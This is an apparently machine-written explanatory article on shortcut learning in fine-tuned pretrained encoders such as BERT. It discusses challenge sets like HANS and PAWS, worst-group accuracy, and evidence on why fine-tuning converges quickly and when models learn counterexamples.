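# Shortcut learning and fast convergence in fine-tuned pretrained language models

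## What fine-tuning is and what counts as a shortcut

Shortcut learning is the tendency of a trained model to rely on a cue that predicts the right answer in its training data but is not part of the task. An image classifier that recognises cows by the grass under them has learned a shortcut. In language, much of the research concerns pretrained encoders such as BERT and RoBERTa. These networks first learn from large amounts of unlabelled text, then learn a single task from labelled examples in a short second round of training called fine-tuning. Accuracy on the new task often comes close to its final value within one to three passes over the labelled data. Some of that speed comes from what the network learned from unlabelled text, and some may come from shortcuts.

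### From encoder to classifier

An encoder turns text into vectors, which are lists of numbers that later computations can use. In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) trained an encoder on about 3.3 billion words of books and English Wikipedia, with no human labels. They picked 15% of the word pieces at random, masked most of those, and adjusted the network to predict the originals from the words on either side. In a second exercise, the network had to predict whether one sentence followed another in the source. The smaller of their two models, BERT-base, has 110 million weights (the numbers that training adjusts). *RoBERTa* (2019) kept the architecture but dropped the second exercise, used bigger batches, and trained for longer on 160 GB of text, compared with BERT's 13 GB.

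None of this produces a label, so fine-tuning adds a small classification layer, called the head. Every BERT input begins with a special marker, and the head takes the vector that the network computes at that position, which has 768 numbers in BERT-base. The head is a table of weights with one row per label. Multiplying the vector by each row gives one score per label, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. For a task with three labels, the head adds 3 × 768 = 2,304 new weights to the 110 million that pretraining has already set. Fine-tuning then adjusts all the weights in the head and encoder together.

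Ordinary fine-tuning adjusts the model to minimise its average loss over the training set. The loss for one example is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives to the correct label. Because the loss depends only on *p*, it is the same whether a high probability is based on the meaning of the sentence or on one telltale word.

Fine-tuning is usually short. Devlin and colleagues used three epochs (full passes over the training set), batches of 32 examples and a learning rate between 2 × 10⁻⁵ and 5 × 10⁻⁵. On a dataset of 392,702 examples, that comes to roughly 36,800 updates. The learning rate sets how far each update moves the weights, and these values are smaller than the 10⁻⁴ used for pretraining at BERT's original batch size. *RoBERTa* allowed up to ten epochs and stopped early according to the score on held-out data. *Visualizing and Understanding the Effectiveness of BERT*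 (2019) used three to five epochs for the pretrained model and eight to sixteen for the same network starting from random weights.

Short fine-tuning runs are still the norm. *MGUP* (2026), a paper on optimisers (the rules that turn gradients into weight updates), fine-tunes RoBERTa-base for three epochs on a standard set of language tasks, though *AdamPM* (2026), also about an optimiser, runs 30 epochs on much the same tasks. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) explain in a footnote to *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* that runs are short because average test accuracy levels off quickly. But average accuracy can hide poor accuracy on some groups of examples.

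### Spurious correlations and shortcuts

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives the standard definition of a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails under more challenging conditions. The paper illustrates this with a small network that learns to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network could therefore tell them apart by shape, by the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller), or by position. It learned to use position. It did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but did no better than random guessing when the researchers moved the shapes around.

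Geirhos and colleagues call shape the intended feature. It is also called the core feature, meaning the property of the input that actually determines the label. Which property that is depends on the task, and so on what people want from the model. Geirhos and colleagues concede that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder", though most people would easily pick shape here.

The literature often conflates spurious correlations with shortcuts, and many claims about shortcuts rest only on evidence of a spurious correlation. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) distinguishes the two formally. A spurious correlation is any correlation between the label and an input feature that is not relevant to solving the task as intended. It is a property of the data and exists before any model is trained. A shortcut appears only when a model bases its decisions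 on such a correlation. For example, finding that the word "never" appears disproportionately often in one class establishes a spurious correlation, but establishing a shortcut requires showing that the trained model's answers depend on the word.

The same survey separates spurious correlations by origin. Some reflect real patterns in the world, such as waterbirds spending more time on water than landbirds do. Others come from data collection, as would happen if every waterbird photo carried a photographer's signature. Collecting more data from the same source doesn't remove either kind.

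### Why an ordinary test set misses the problem

Suppose a dataset has 1,000 training examples and a cue points to the correct label in 900 of them. The other 100 are counterexamples, in which the cue points to the wrong label (many papers call them minority examples). A rule that uses only the cue scores 90% on the training set. Researchers normally set aside a random part of the same data as a test set, so the rule scores about 90% there too, even though it scores 0% on the counterexamples.

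A second model that uses the core feature instead of the cue, and misclassifies one example in ten at random, also scores 90%. Accuracy on the held-out test set therefore doesn't distinguish the two models.

Real models tend to be mixtures, and for these it's useful to write the sum out. If a share *s* of the test examples agrees with the cue, then

accuracy = *s* × (accuracy where the cue is right) + (1 − *s*) × (accuracy on counterexamples).

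With *s* = 0.9, a model that gets 98% of the first kind right and half of the second scores 0.882 + 0.05, or 93.2%. That would look like a good result on a task with two labels, even though the model does no better than chance when the cue misleads. With *s* = 0.5, the same model scores 74%.

A challenge set is a test set that changes *s* so that the suspected cue no longer predicts the label. Du, He and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcut Learning of Large Language Models in Natural Language Understanding*, describe the contrast with ordinary testing in terms of distributions. Measuring in-distribution accuracy assumes that inputs and labels have the same joint distribution in training and testing, P_train(X, Y) = P_test(X, Y), and a challenge set deliberately breaks that equality. If the cue agrees with the label in all 1,000 examples, no split of the original data will contain a counterexample,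 so someone has to write new ones.

### Three tasks and their cues

Much of the evidence comes from a handful of datasets. The most used is MNLI (also called MultiNLI), introduced in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017). Its task is natural language inference, in which a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the hypothesis follows from the premise (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). For example, "At 8:34, the Boston Center controller received a third transmission from American 11" entails "The Boston Center controller got a third transmission from American 11." The corpus has 433,000 pairs, 392,702 of them for training. Williams and colleagues took the premises from existing text and paid people to write three hypotheses for each, one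 per label. The classes are therefore nearly equal in size, and a model that always gives the most common label would be right about 36% of the time. The writers' habits left cues in the hypotheses, especially negation words.

In the example just given, almost every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that models use such overlap as a sign of entailment. They counted the MNLI training pairs in which the premise contains all the words of the hypothesis, and found 2,158 that support the rule and 261 that contradict it. That is 89% agreement, very close to the invented 900 in 1,000. And 133 of the 261 have a negation in the premise that is missing from the hypothesis, so a model could deal with about half of the counterexamples by means of a second cue and never learn anything about sentence structure.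 (Pairs with complete overlap make up only 0.6% of the training set, though. This strict form of the cue can't account for much of anyone's MNLI score, whatever it does on other sentences.)

To test this suspicion, McCoy and colleagues built HANS, a challenge set of 30,000 pairs generated from templates. All the pairs have complete word overlap, but in half of them the premise does not entail the hypothesis: "The doctor was paid by the actor" does not imply "The doctor paid the actor." The set tests the general overlap rule and two narrower versions, in which the hypothesis is an unbroken stretch of the premise or a complete grammatical unit within it. A model that always answers "entailment" would score 50%, the same as chance, so the two halves need separate scores. BERT, which scored 84.1% on MNLI, was nearly perfect on the half of HANS where overlap correctly signalled entailment and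 far below chance on the other half, with 0% on pairs that swap subject and object. HANS is harder than MNLI for people too, since crowdworkers averaged 76% on a sample of it, against 92% for the same population on MNLI. But difficulty alone doesn't explain BERT's errors, because nearly all of them were on the half where overlap was misleading, while the crowdworkers did equally well on both halves.

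QQP (Quora Question Pairs) has some 400,000 pairs of questions from the website Quora, and the task is to decide whether the two questions in a pair are paraphrases. Word overlap is again the cue, partly because people who rephrase a question naturally reuse its words. The way the pairs were collected made the cue stronger. According to *PAWS* (Zhang, Baldridge and He, 2019), the non-paraphrases are mostly related questions, few of which share many words. Only 20% of the roughly 1,000 pairs made of exactly the same words are not paraphrases.

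PAWS is a challenge set built largely by swapping words within real sentences and having people judge the results. For example, "Can a bad person become good?" and "Can a good person become bad?" share every word but mean different things. BERT trained on QQP scored over 90% on QQP but 33% on the Quora part of PAWS. *Increasing Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Forgettable Examples* (2019) reports nearly the same numbers, 91.3% and 32.2%, though the second comes from only 677 question pairs. About 31% of the pairs in the Quora part of PAWS are true paraphrases, so BERT did barely better than a rule that always answers "paraphrase".

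Unlike the other two datasets, CivilComments has a social cue, which is the mention of a demographic identity. The commonly used version comes from *WILDS* (2020), a collection of datasets for testing models under shifts in the data. This version contains 450,000 online comments. Crowdworkers labelled each one as toxic or not and recorded any mention of eight demographic identities. A classifier may learn to treat the word "Muslim" as a sign of toxicity and then flag a harmless comment such as (to invent one) "My Muslim neighbours run the bakery on the corner." The test data already contains counterexamples like this, so researchers score them separately from the rest instead of using a challenge set.

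### Worst-group accuracy

To score them separately, researchers group the examples by their combination of label and cue. Here is an invented set of 1,000 comments in which the cue again agrees with the label 900 times.

| | Identity mentioned | No identity mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 450 comments, 98% correct | 50 comments, 60% correct |
| Not toxic | 50 comments, 40% correct | 450 comments, 98% correct |

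The classifier gets 932 of the 1,000 comments right, for an average accuracy of 93.2%. Its worst-group accuracy is 40%, the lowest figure in the table, for harmless comments that mention an identity. CivilComments works the same way but has 16 groups, one for each combination of eight identities and two labels.

The gap also appears in real datasets. Sagawa and colleagues divided MNLI into six groups, one for each of the three labels with and without a negation word. The smallest group, entailment with negation, had 1,521 of their 206,175 training examples. A fine-tuned BERT had an average test accuracy of 82.5%, but only 65.7% on its worst group. Its training accuracy was at least 99.9% in every group, so it had fitted the training counterexamples almost without error and still failed on new ones. *Gradient Matching for Domain Generalization* (2021) found that, of the methods it compared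 on CivilComments, ordinary training had the highest average accuracy and the lowest worst-group accuracy.

Newer work still uses these groups. *Fisher-Glass Learning* (2026) includes a CivilComments classifier that correctly labels only 44.0% of non-toxic comments mentioning Black people and flags the rest as toxic. The classifier trains in about a minute, so this figure illustrates the measure better than it represents BERT. In *Shortcuts in the Tail*, Sun and Troitskii (2026) study gaps between groups in models already trained to follow instructions, and report that fine-tuning often introduces spurious correlations in these models too.

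Worst-group accuracy can only reveal reliance on cues that someone has already identified, because the groups are defined by those cues. The estimate is also noisy when a group is small. A low score does not by itself prove that a model uses a shortcut, because the examples in that group may simply be harder. The human scores on HANS were meant to check for this.

People watch average accuracy during fine-tuning, but a fast rise doesn't show what the model has learned. Accuracy can reach 90% in the first epoch whether the model is using its knowledge of language or has found a cue that predicts the correct label 90% of the time.

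## How fast fine-tuned encoders reach high accuracy, and why

A pretrained encoder can learn a task quickly without using any shortcut, because it has already learned much of what the task requires during pretraining. Several studies, most from 2019 to 2021, investigate how this happens. Some track the model's scores across epochs, and others compare the network before and after fine-tuning.

### Three phases of fine-tuning

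Tänzer, Ruder and Rei (2021), in *Memorisation versus Generalisation in Pre-trained Language Models*, tracked BERT-base during fine-tuning on data that included deliberately wrong labels, assigned at random. A model can't infer these labels from the text, so it can fit them only by memorising them. Its score on these examples therefore shows when memorisation begins.

Tänzer and colleagues mainly used CoNLL03, a named entity recognition dataset. The model labels each word as part of the name of a person, place, organisation or other entity, or as no name at all. Because this task has a label for every word, the results may not carry over exactly to tasks such as MNLI that have one label per text. They shuffled between 0% and 50% of the training labels and divided training into three phases. In the first, fitting, the training and validation scores both rise quickly as the model learns common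 patterns. In the second, settling, neither score changes much for several epochs, and this plateau is shorter when there is more noise. In the third, memorisation, the training score rises again as the model fits the wrong labels, and the validation score falls.

The wrong labels did little harm before that last phase. With 30% noise, the validation score in the settling phase was only about 0.9 points lower than with clean data. During this phase, BERT predicted the shuffled labels less accurately than chance, because it kept giving those words the labels that fitted the general pattern. When no labels were shuffled, the validation score didn't fall however long training went on.

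Tänzer and colleagues recorded the epoch in which BERT first classified each training example correctly, which was usually one of the earliest. In the third and fourth epochs it learned no new examples, whatever the level of noise, and after that it learned mostly noise. Examples with shuffled labels also had a distinctly high loss. After four epochs, splitting the data into a low-loss and a high-loss group identified the shuffled examples with an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 94% to 98%. This is useful for cleaning data, but a model that relies on a cue will also have a high loss on a correctly labelled counterexample, so the loss alone can't distinguish a labelling mistake from an example that is important for the model to learn.

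Tänzer and colleagues count an example as forgotten if the model classifies it correctly after one epoch and wrongly after the next. Pretrained BERT forgot about 3% of the CoNLL03 examples it had learned, compared with about 80% for a bi-LSTM, an older kind of network that reads a sentence word by word in both directions. Most of this gap has to do with the network and its training set-up, since the BERT architecture with random starting weights forgot only 9.9%. The settling phase did depend on pretraining, because the randomly initialised BERT fitted more and more of the shuffled labels as training went on, with no plateau. RoBERTa and DeBERTa, a later encoder, went through the same three phases as the pretrained BERT.

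This fast early learning applies only to patterns that are common in the data. When the researchers removed all but a fixed number of the sentences containing a particular class, such as place names, BERT needed about 25 examples before it began to predict that class at all, and its score levelled off at around 100 examples. On JNLPBA, a biomedical dataset, it needed nearly 50 examples to begin predicting the class. Counterexamples to a cue are also rare, but they usually have a common label, so these thresholds don't transfer directly to them.

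### The loss surface around the starting weights

Fine-tuning may progress quickly at first partly because pretraining leaves the weights at a good starting point. In 2019, *Visualizing and Understanding the Effectiveness of BERT* examined this for BERT-large, the larger of the two original BERT models, on four tasks including MNLI.

Think of the loss as the height of a landscape in which every position is one setting of the weights. Nobody can draw a landscape with some 340 million dimensions, so the paper plots a flat slice of it. Let θ₀ be the pretrained weights and θ₁ the weights after fine-tuning. The first axis is the direction from one to the other, δ₁ = θ₁ − θ₀. The second, δ₂, is the direction in which the weights move when the same encoder learns a different task. The height at each point is then

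f(α, β) = J(θ₀ + αδ₁ + βδ₂),

where J is the training loss. The point (0, 0) is the pretrained encoder and (1, 0) is the fine-tuned one. The researchers drew the same kind of plot for a network with BERT's architecture and random starting weights.

When training started from BERT's weights, the loss fell smoothly along a fairly direct path into a wide region of low loss, and the direction of the first epoch already led there. When training started from random weights, its direction in the first few epochs differed from its final direction, the loss surface was less smooth, and training ended in a narrower region. The final loss also tended to be higher, despite more epochs. On RTE, a small entailment dataset, the randomly initialised network's loss barely fell in the first few epochs.

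The wide region may also explain why longer training does so little harm. When BERT was trained on MRPC, a paraphrase dataset with about 3,700 training pairs, for twenty epochs beyond the usual five, its weights stayed close to where they had been after epoch five, and held-out performance was about the same.

These plots show the loss surface in only two directions and can miss how it changes in others. They also hold the classification head at its final values, so their starting point is a pretrained encoder with an already trained head. The held-out data came from the same source as the training data, so the plots can't show whether a model sits in a wide region of low loss because it uses sentence structure or because it uses word overlap.

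### Long runs and failed runs

Fine-tuning doesn't always converge quickly, or at all. Mosbach, Andriushchenko and Klakow (2020), in *On the Stability of Fine-Tuning BERT*, studied runs that fail, meaning that the model ends up no more accurate than a rule that always gives the most common label. BERT-large on RTE is a bad case. With the standard three-epoch recipe, its mean accuracy over 25 random seeds was 50.9%, against 53% for the most-common-label rule, although the best seed reached 67.5%. (BERT-base had no such trouble.)

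Earlier work had attributed failed runs to small datasets or to the model forgetting what it had learned in pretraining. Mosbach and colleagues tested both explanations. When they cut three datasets to 1,000 examples each, many more runs failed after three epochs, but nearly all of these failures disappeared when they trained for as many updates as on the full data. Forgetting turned out to result from the failures rather than cause them. In failed runs on RTE, the training loss stayed near 0.69, or −ln(1/2), the loss of a model that gives each of two labels a probability of one half, so these models had never learned the new task. The gradients, which determine how far and in which direction each weight moves, had become vanishingly small in the lower layers.

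Their remedy is to train for 20 epochs instead of three and to keep the early updates small. To keep them small, they use a correction in Adam, the usual optimiser, that the original BERT recipe left out. At update *t* it multiplies the learning rate by √(1 − 0.999ᵗ) / (1 − 0.9ᵗ), which is about 0.15 at the tenth update and 0.8 at the thousandth. With both changes, mean accuracy on RTE rose to 67.3%, and the standard deviation across seeds fell from 4.5 to 2.7 points. On CoLA, a task of judging whether sentences are grammatical, the standard deviation fell from 25.6 to 1.8 points.

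The extra epochs caused no overfitting. Held-out accuracy on RTE didn't degrade even when the training loss was as low as 10⁻⁵. But runs with almost the same training loss differed noticeably in held-out accuracy, so training can reach quite different solutions even when the loss is near zero.

Epochs are a rather poor unit of training speed because their length depends on dataset size. RTE has 2,491 training examples in this study, so 20 epochs in batches of 16 take about 3,100 updates. A single epoch on MNLI, in batches of 32, takes about 12,300 updates. A model reported to converge within one epoch on a large dataset has therefore still had a lot of training.

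### Information already in the encoder

The head can learn quickly if the encoder's vectors already contain what the task needs, in a form that a small classifier can use. Researchers check this with probes. They freeze the encoder's weights and train only a small classifier on its vectors to predict some property of the words.

In *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?*, Merchant, Rahimtoroghi and colleagues (2020) probed BERT-base on eight tasks. A probe can do well partly by learning the task itself, so its scores need to be compared with baselines. For named entities, the probe's F1 score was 96.2%, compared with 89.6% when it had only BERT's context-free word vectors and 86.2% when it had the vectors of an untrained BERT. The gaps were larger for relations such as the one between a cause and its effect, where the three scores were 79.5%, 58.8% and 39.0%.

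Those probes were shallow networks, so a high score doesn't prove that a linear layer could extract the same information. The structural probe, which Merchant and colleagues took from earlier work, is linear. It multiplies each word's vector h by a learned matrix B and tests whether the squared distance ‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖² between words *i* and *j* matches the number of steps between them in the sentence's grammatical tree. The earlier work found that BERT learns this information during pretraining, while simple word vectors lack it.

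Fine-tuning left most of the information in place. After training on MNLI, seven of the eight probe scores had dropped by less than a point, and the eighth by 2.2. Yet BERT trained on MNLI failed completely on the HANS pairs with subject and object swapped. The model probably still encoded sentence structure but didn't use it, as Merchant and colleagues suggest. A probe shows what a classifier could extract from the vectors, but the fine-tuned model may rely on other information.

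The frozen vectors can account for only part of the accuracy. Merchant and colleagues point to earlier results in which task performance got worse with the whole encoder frozen, so something in the encoder has to change.

### How few directions of change are enough

Suppose fine-tuning could move the weights only along a few hundred fixed directions, instead of adjusting each of them separately. Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, found that this is often enough to get most of the way. They wrote the fine-tuned weights as

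θ = θ₀ + P(z),

where θ₀ is the starting weights, z is a list of *d* trainable numbers, and P is a fixed random projection that spreads those numbers over all the weights of the encoder and head. Training starts from z = 0, which is the pretrained model, and adjusts only z. The intrinsic dimension *d*₉₀ is the smallest *d* at which the model reaches 90% of the score that ordinary fine-tuning reaches. Finding it means training over and over with different values of *d*. The table gives their estimates from a version of the method that also learns how strongly to change each layer.

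| Model | MRPC | QQP |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 1,608 | 8,030 |
| BERT-large | 1,037 | 1,200 |
| RoBERTa-base | 896 | 896 |
| RoBERTa-large | 207 | 774 |

RoBERTa-large has about 355 million weights, but training 207 numbers was enough for MRPC. The true minimum may be lower, since random directions are unlikely to be the best ones.

Aghajanyan and colleagues also pretrained a RoBERTa-base from scratch and measured *d*₉₀ on six datasets after every 10,000 updates. *d*₉₀ fell steadily, although pretraining involved none of the six tasks. Harder tasks consistently needed more dimensions than easier ones. This is decent evidence that pretraining makes later tasks simpler to learn. It is only indirect evidence about speed, because the experiments measured dimensions rather than updates, and the paper leaves open whether ordinary fine-tuning stays within such a small space.

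The 90% threshold is also lenient. If ordinary fine-tuning reaches 90% accuracy, a model needs only 81% to meet the threshold, which allows nearly twice as many errors. A rule based only on a cue that agrees with the label 90% of the time would pass. A low intrinsic dimension could therefore mean that pretraining has made the real task simple, or that a rule simpler than the real task is enough to get most of the accuracy.

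The paper then derives a bound on test error, which allows for test error exceeding training error by an amount that grows with √(*d*/*m*), where *m* is the number of training examples. Fewer dimensions or more data make the bound tighter. But the bound assumes that test and training examples come from the same distribution, so a shortcut can satisfy it as well as any other rule.

*Few Dimensions are Enough* (2025) examines how much of the encoder's output a task needs. It fine-tunes BERT on GLUE, a set of language tasks that includes MNLI, QQP, MRPC and RTE, and selects only a few of the numbers in BERT's vectors for the classifier to use. Experiments with two or three numbers from the hidden layers suggested a lot of redundancy between layers. This is consistent with the encoder having more capacity than these tasks require, though it doesn't measure the number of directions in which the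 weights must move.

### Which layers change

Merchant and colleagues found that fine-tuning mostly changes the top layers of the encoder, which suggests that it doesn't have to rebuild the whole network. They measured how similar the vectors of each pair of 5,000 word pieces were at a given layer, then correlated these similarities between the pretrained and the fine-tuned network. A score of 1 would mean that the layer had kept the same pattern of similarities. After fine-tuning on MNLI, even the second-to-last layer scored 0.84 on Wikipedia sentences. Fine-tuning on SQuAD, a question-answering task, left the first seven layers largely unchanged. Fine-tuning on grammatical parsing changed the network from the fourth or fifth layer upwards, which is odd because the probes could already extract a lot of grammar from the frozen vectors.

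They then checked whether the changes mattered for accuracy. Freezing the lower layers barely reduced MNLI accuracy until the freezing reached the last two layers. They also removed the upper layers before fine-tuning, and report that three layers were enough for a comparable MNLI score (in the caption to their graph, they say more cautiously that the score approaches the full model's by layer six). They conclude that relatively shallow processing can resolve most MNLI examples, even though natural language inference can be complex. This could be because the pretrained features are good or because the dataset is undemanding.

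*Visualizing and Understanding the Effectiveness of BERT* reset eight of the 24 layers at a time in fine-tuned BERT-large models to their pretrained weights. On MNLI, accuracy was 86.5% before the change and 86.7% with the lowest eight layers reset. Resetting the middle eight lowered it to 84.7%, and resetting the top eight lowered it to 32.9%, about chance for three labels. The difference between middle and top layers was much smaller on MRPC, where resetting the middle layers lowered the score by 10 points and resetting the top ones lowered it by 12.

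Even the upper layers keep much of what they learned in pretraining. *A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT* (2021) compared BERT-base during fine-tuning with its pretrained version and found a correlation above 0.5 in those layers.

Merchant and colleagues raise a more mundane possibility, that the upper layers change most simply because they receive the largest updates. Training works backwards from the loss at the top of the network, and gradients tend to shrink on the way down. Billa (2026) tested this in *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning*. In 189 of 190 ordinary runs, on BERT, RoBERTa and several other kinds of network, layers closer to the output changed more. Billa then rescaled the updates so that each step changed every layer by 0.1% of its own size.

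BERT-base still showed the pattern with equal steps. The slope of change against depth fell only from 0.265 to 0.238 when the model trained further on predicting masked words, and it rose on the three other tasks, though in some cases only slightly. In Pythia-160m, a small text-generating model, the slope for ordinary next-word prediction fell from 0.131 to zero. The size of the updates therefore doesn't fully explain the pattern in BERT, though it may in some other models. However, none of these experiments trained a new head on a labelled classification task, and the BERT runs with equal steps lasted one epoch, while the ordinary runs lasted three.

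### Newer encoders

Most of this evidence is older than the encoders someone might choose for a project today. The best known of these is ModernBERT, which *Smarter, Better, Faster, Longer* (2024) introduced as an updated BERT that accepts texts of up to 8,192 tokens (words or pieces of words). The base version averages 88.4 on GLUE, against 86.4 for RoBERTa-base and 88.1 for DeBERTaV3-base, but these final scores don't show how quickly the models reached them. The studies of training phases, loss surfaces and intrinsic dimension all came before ModernBERT, and Billa's 15 models don't include it, so the same explanations seem to be largely untested on it.

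Some evidence suggests that fine-tuning encoders can still be unstable. Antoun, Sagot and Seddah (2025), in *ModernBERT or DeBERTaV3?*, pretrained a French ModernBERT on the same text as existing French versions of DeBERTaV3 and RoBERTa, to rule out data differences as an explanation for the results. ModernBERT scored 83.3% on a French entailment test, between the DeBERTaV3 model (84.8%) and the RoBERTa model (81.8%). But in several fine-tuning runs on a question-answering dataset, only the ModernBERT variants failed to converge, and the final version was particularly sensitive to the learning rate. *MaxPoolBERT* (2025) still describes fine-tuning of the older BERT as unstable too.

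Antoun and colleagues also fine-tuned checkpoints from different points in pretraining. Scores on entity recognition levelled off fairly early for most models, while scores on question answering kept improving. This suggests that encoders learn the features for some tasks much earlier in pretraining than for others.

A direct test of the head start would compare learning curves with the encoder trainable and with it frozen. *A Diversity Diet for a Healthier Model* (2026) has a suitable set-up. It fine-tunes French ModernBERT models both with all weights trainable and with the encoder frozen so that only the head learns, and uses the frozen version to assess the encoder's quality.

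### Why average accuracy can't identify the source

These explanations don't require a shortcut or rule one out. Good pretrained features can make shortcuts easier to learn. If an encoder's vectors make it easy to find the subject of a sentence, they probably make it at least as easy to detect the word "never", and the head can learn to rely on either. Useful pretrained features and shortcuts may therefore both speed up the same run.

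A curve of average accuracy over epochs can hide reliance on a cue, just as a single test score can. Suppose again that a cue agrees with the label in 90% of the examples. One model might go from 91% after the first epoch to 94% after the third, both where the cue is correct and on the counterexamples. Another might stay at 99% where the cue is correct and go from 19% to 49% on the counterexamples. Both models would average 91% after the first epoch and 94% after the third. To see the difference, researchers have to score the counterexamples separately during training.

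## What is learned first: evidence from training runs

Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, fine-tuned BERT-base on MNLI and QQP for 20 epochs instead of the usual three. After each epoch, they measured accuracy on held-out data from the same source as the training data and on a challenge set of counterexamples (HANS for MNLI, PAWS for QQP).

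### Counterexamples take longer

In-distribution accuracy levelled off around epoch 3 on both tasks, while accuracy on the challenge sets kept rising until about epoch 10. Training would have seemed complete around epoch 3 to anyone tracking only in-distribution accuracy.

HANS differs from MNLI in other ways, since its sentences come from templates, so Tu and colleagues also tracked counterexamples within MNLI itself. They selected the non-entailment pairs in which at least 80% of the hypothesis words also occur in the premise. The training loss on these pairs took more than 15 epochs to approach zero, much longer than the average loss. Held-out accuracy levelled off around epoch 10 on the counterexamples and about epoch 5 on all pairs together.

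This matters for early stopping, the common practice of ending a run once the held-out score stops improving. If that score is average in-distribution accuracy, early stopping selects a model that could still learn more from the counterexamples. Training for the standard three epochs has the same effect. Stopping based on held-out loss could be worse, because Tu and colleagues found that this loss rose during the later epochs even though average accuracy hardly changed.

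Their headline scores also depend on the kind of selection they warn about, because for each run they kept the model with the best in-distribution accuracy. That accuracy is nearly flat after the first few epochs, so small fluctuations determine which epoch is chosen. This may partly explain why the HANS scores varied much more between random seeds (a standard deviation of 3.4 points) than the MNLI scores did (0.1 points).

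### How much longer training helps

The longer runs raised BERT-base's score on HANS to 62.5%, from the 53.8% reported by McCoy and colleagues, and its score on MNLI to 84.5%, from 84.0%. Part of the difference on HANS could come from software or other settings, because the runs came from two different research groups. Three-epoch scores also vary between studies. Min, Yang and Wein (2025), in *When Does Meaning Backfire?*, got 52% on HANS, averaged over ten seeds, and cite 57% from earlier work with the same set-up. The gain from longer training is therefore somewhere between 5 and 10 points. Min and colleagues provide independent support, reporting that training beyond ten epochs significantly improved HANS accuracy in all their settings, but they give no figures.

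A score of 62.5% is still poor on a test where guessing gives 50%. If the model remained almost perfect on the half of HANS where overlap correctly signals entailment, it got only about a quarter of the other half right. BERT-base's score also varied across the three kinds of overlap that HANS tests: 75.8% for general word overlap, 59.1% when the hypothesis is a complete grammatical unit of the premise, and 52.7% when it is an unbroken stretch of the premise.

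That ranking fits the training data. Tu and colleagues found 727 non-entailment pairs in MNLI whose hypothesis words all occur in the premise. McCoy and colleagues, evidently counting differently, found 261. Of the 727 pairs, 85% were of the general kind, and BERT did best where it had the most counterexamples. When Tu and colleagues removed such pairs from the training set, accuracy on HANS dropped towards chance.

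The longer runs helped very little on PAWS. BERT-base scored 36.1%, up from 33.5% in earlier work but still close to the score from always answering "paraphrase". QQP contains just 247 non-paraphrase pairs whose sentences use exactly the same words, and these seem hard to learn from. When Tu and colleagues trained models directly on HANS examples, accuracy quickly reached 100%. With the same number of PAWS examples (11,990), it climbed slowly to around 90%. PAWS sentences are also longer, averaging 20.7 words against 9.2 for HANS. Longer fine-tuning is therefore an easy remedy when the data contains enough counterexamples that models can learn from, but it can't make up for missing ones.

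On PAWS, a BERT model trained from random starting weights scored 40.6%, higher than the pretrained BERT-base, although it was much worse on QQP itself (83.0% against 90.8%). A weaker model can look more robust on a challenge set because it applies the cue less consistently, which brings its score closer to 50%.

### Fitting a counterexample without learning from it

A model with low training loss on counterexamples may have memorised them instead of learning the core feature. That would explain why Sagawa and colleagues' model fitted its training counterexamples but failed on new ones.

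*Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025) traces this kind of failure to a small set of neurons that strongly affect accuracy on the training counterexamples but have little effect on other examples. What these neurons store doesn't carry over to new counterexamples, so test accuracy on them stays low.

In Tu and colleagues' training runs, accuracy on held-out counterexamples stopped improving around epoch 10, but training loss was still falling after epoch 15. The last few epochs probably added little except memorisation. Accuracy on held-out counterexamples is therefore a better guide than training loss to how long a run should last.

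### Do models learn telltale words in the first epoch?

Tu and colleagues tracked one cue they already knew about. In *Towards Interpreting and Mitigating Shortcut Learning Behavior of NLU Models*, Du, Manjunatha and colleagues (2021) tried to cover all single-word cues at once, and concluded that models pick up shortcuts very early in training. They measured which words are associated with a label in the data, then checked whether a trained model relies on those words.

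For the first part they use local mutual information (LMI). For a word *w* and a label *y*, it is

LMI(*w*, *y*) = *p*(*w*, *y*) × log( *p*(*y* | *w*) / *p*(*y*) ).

Here *p*(*w*, *y*) is the share of all word occurrences in the training set that are *w* in an example labelled *y*. (The paper describes the denominator of *p*(*w*, *y*) as the number of unique words, but *p*(*w*, *y*) is a probability only if the denominator counts every occurrence.) The fraction compares how often *y* is the label when *w* is present with how often it is the label in general. If the word has no association with the label, the fraction is 1 and its logarithm is zero.

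The table gives the LMI between three words and the label "contradiction" in an invented dataset, calculated with natural logarithms. The dataset has 90,000 word occurrences, a third of them in contradictions.

| Word | Occurrences | In contradictions | *p*(*y* given *w*) / *p*(*y*) | LMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 6,000 | 2,200 | 1.1 | 0.00233 |
| never | 90 | 75 | 2.5 | 0.00076 |
| glacier | 3 | 3 | 3.0 | 0.00004 |

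"The" has three times the LMI of "never" because it is so common, even though "never" is a strong cue and "the" is almost useless. The first factor in the formula increases with a word's frequency. This keeps out flukes such as "glacier", but it also makes a list of high-LMI words partly a list of common words. Du and colleagues call the top 5% of words the head of the distribution and report that it typically contains stop words (such as "the" and "is"), negation words, punctuation and numbers.

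The second part uses attributions, which are scores for how much each input word contributed to a prediction. The method, integrated gradients, starts with all the word vectors set to zero and moves to the real vectors in 50 steps. At each step it measures how sensitive the probability of the correct label is to each vector. Averaging these sensitivities and multiplying by the total change in the vector gives the word's contribution, which is then reduced to a single number.

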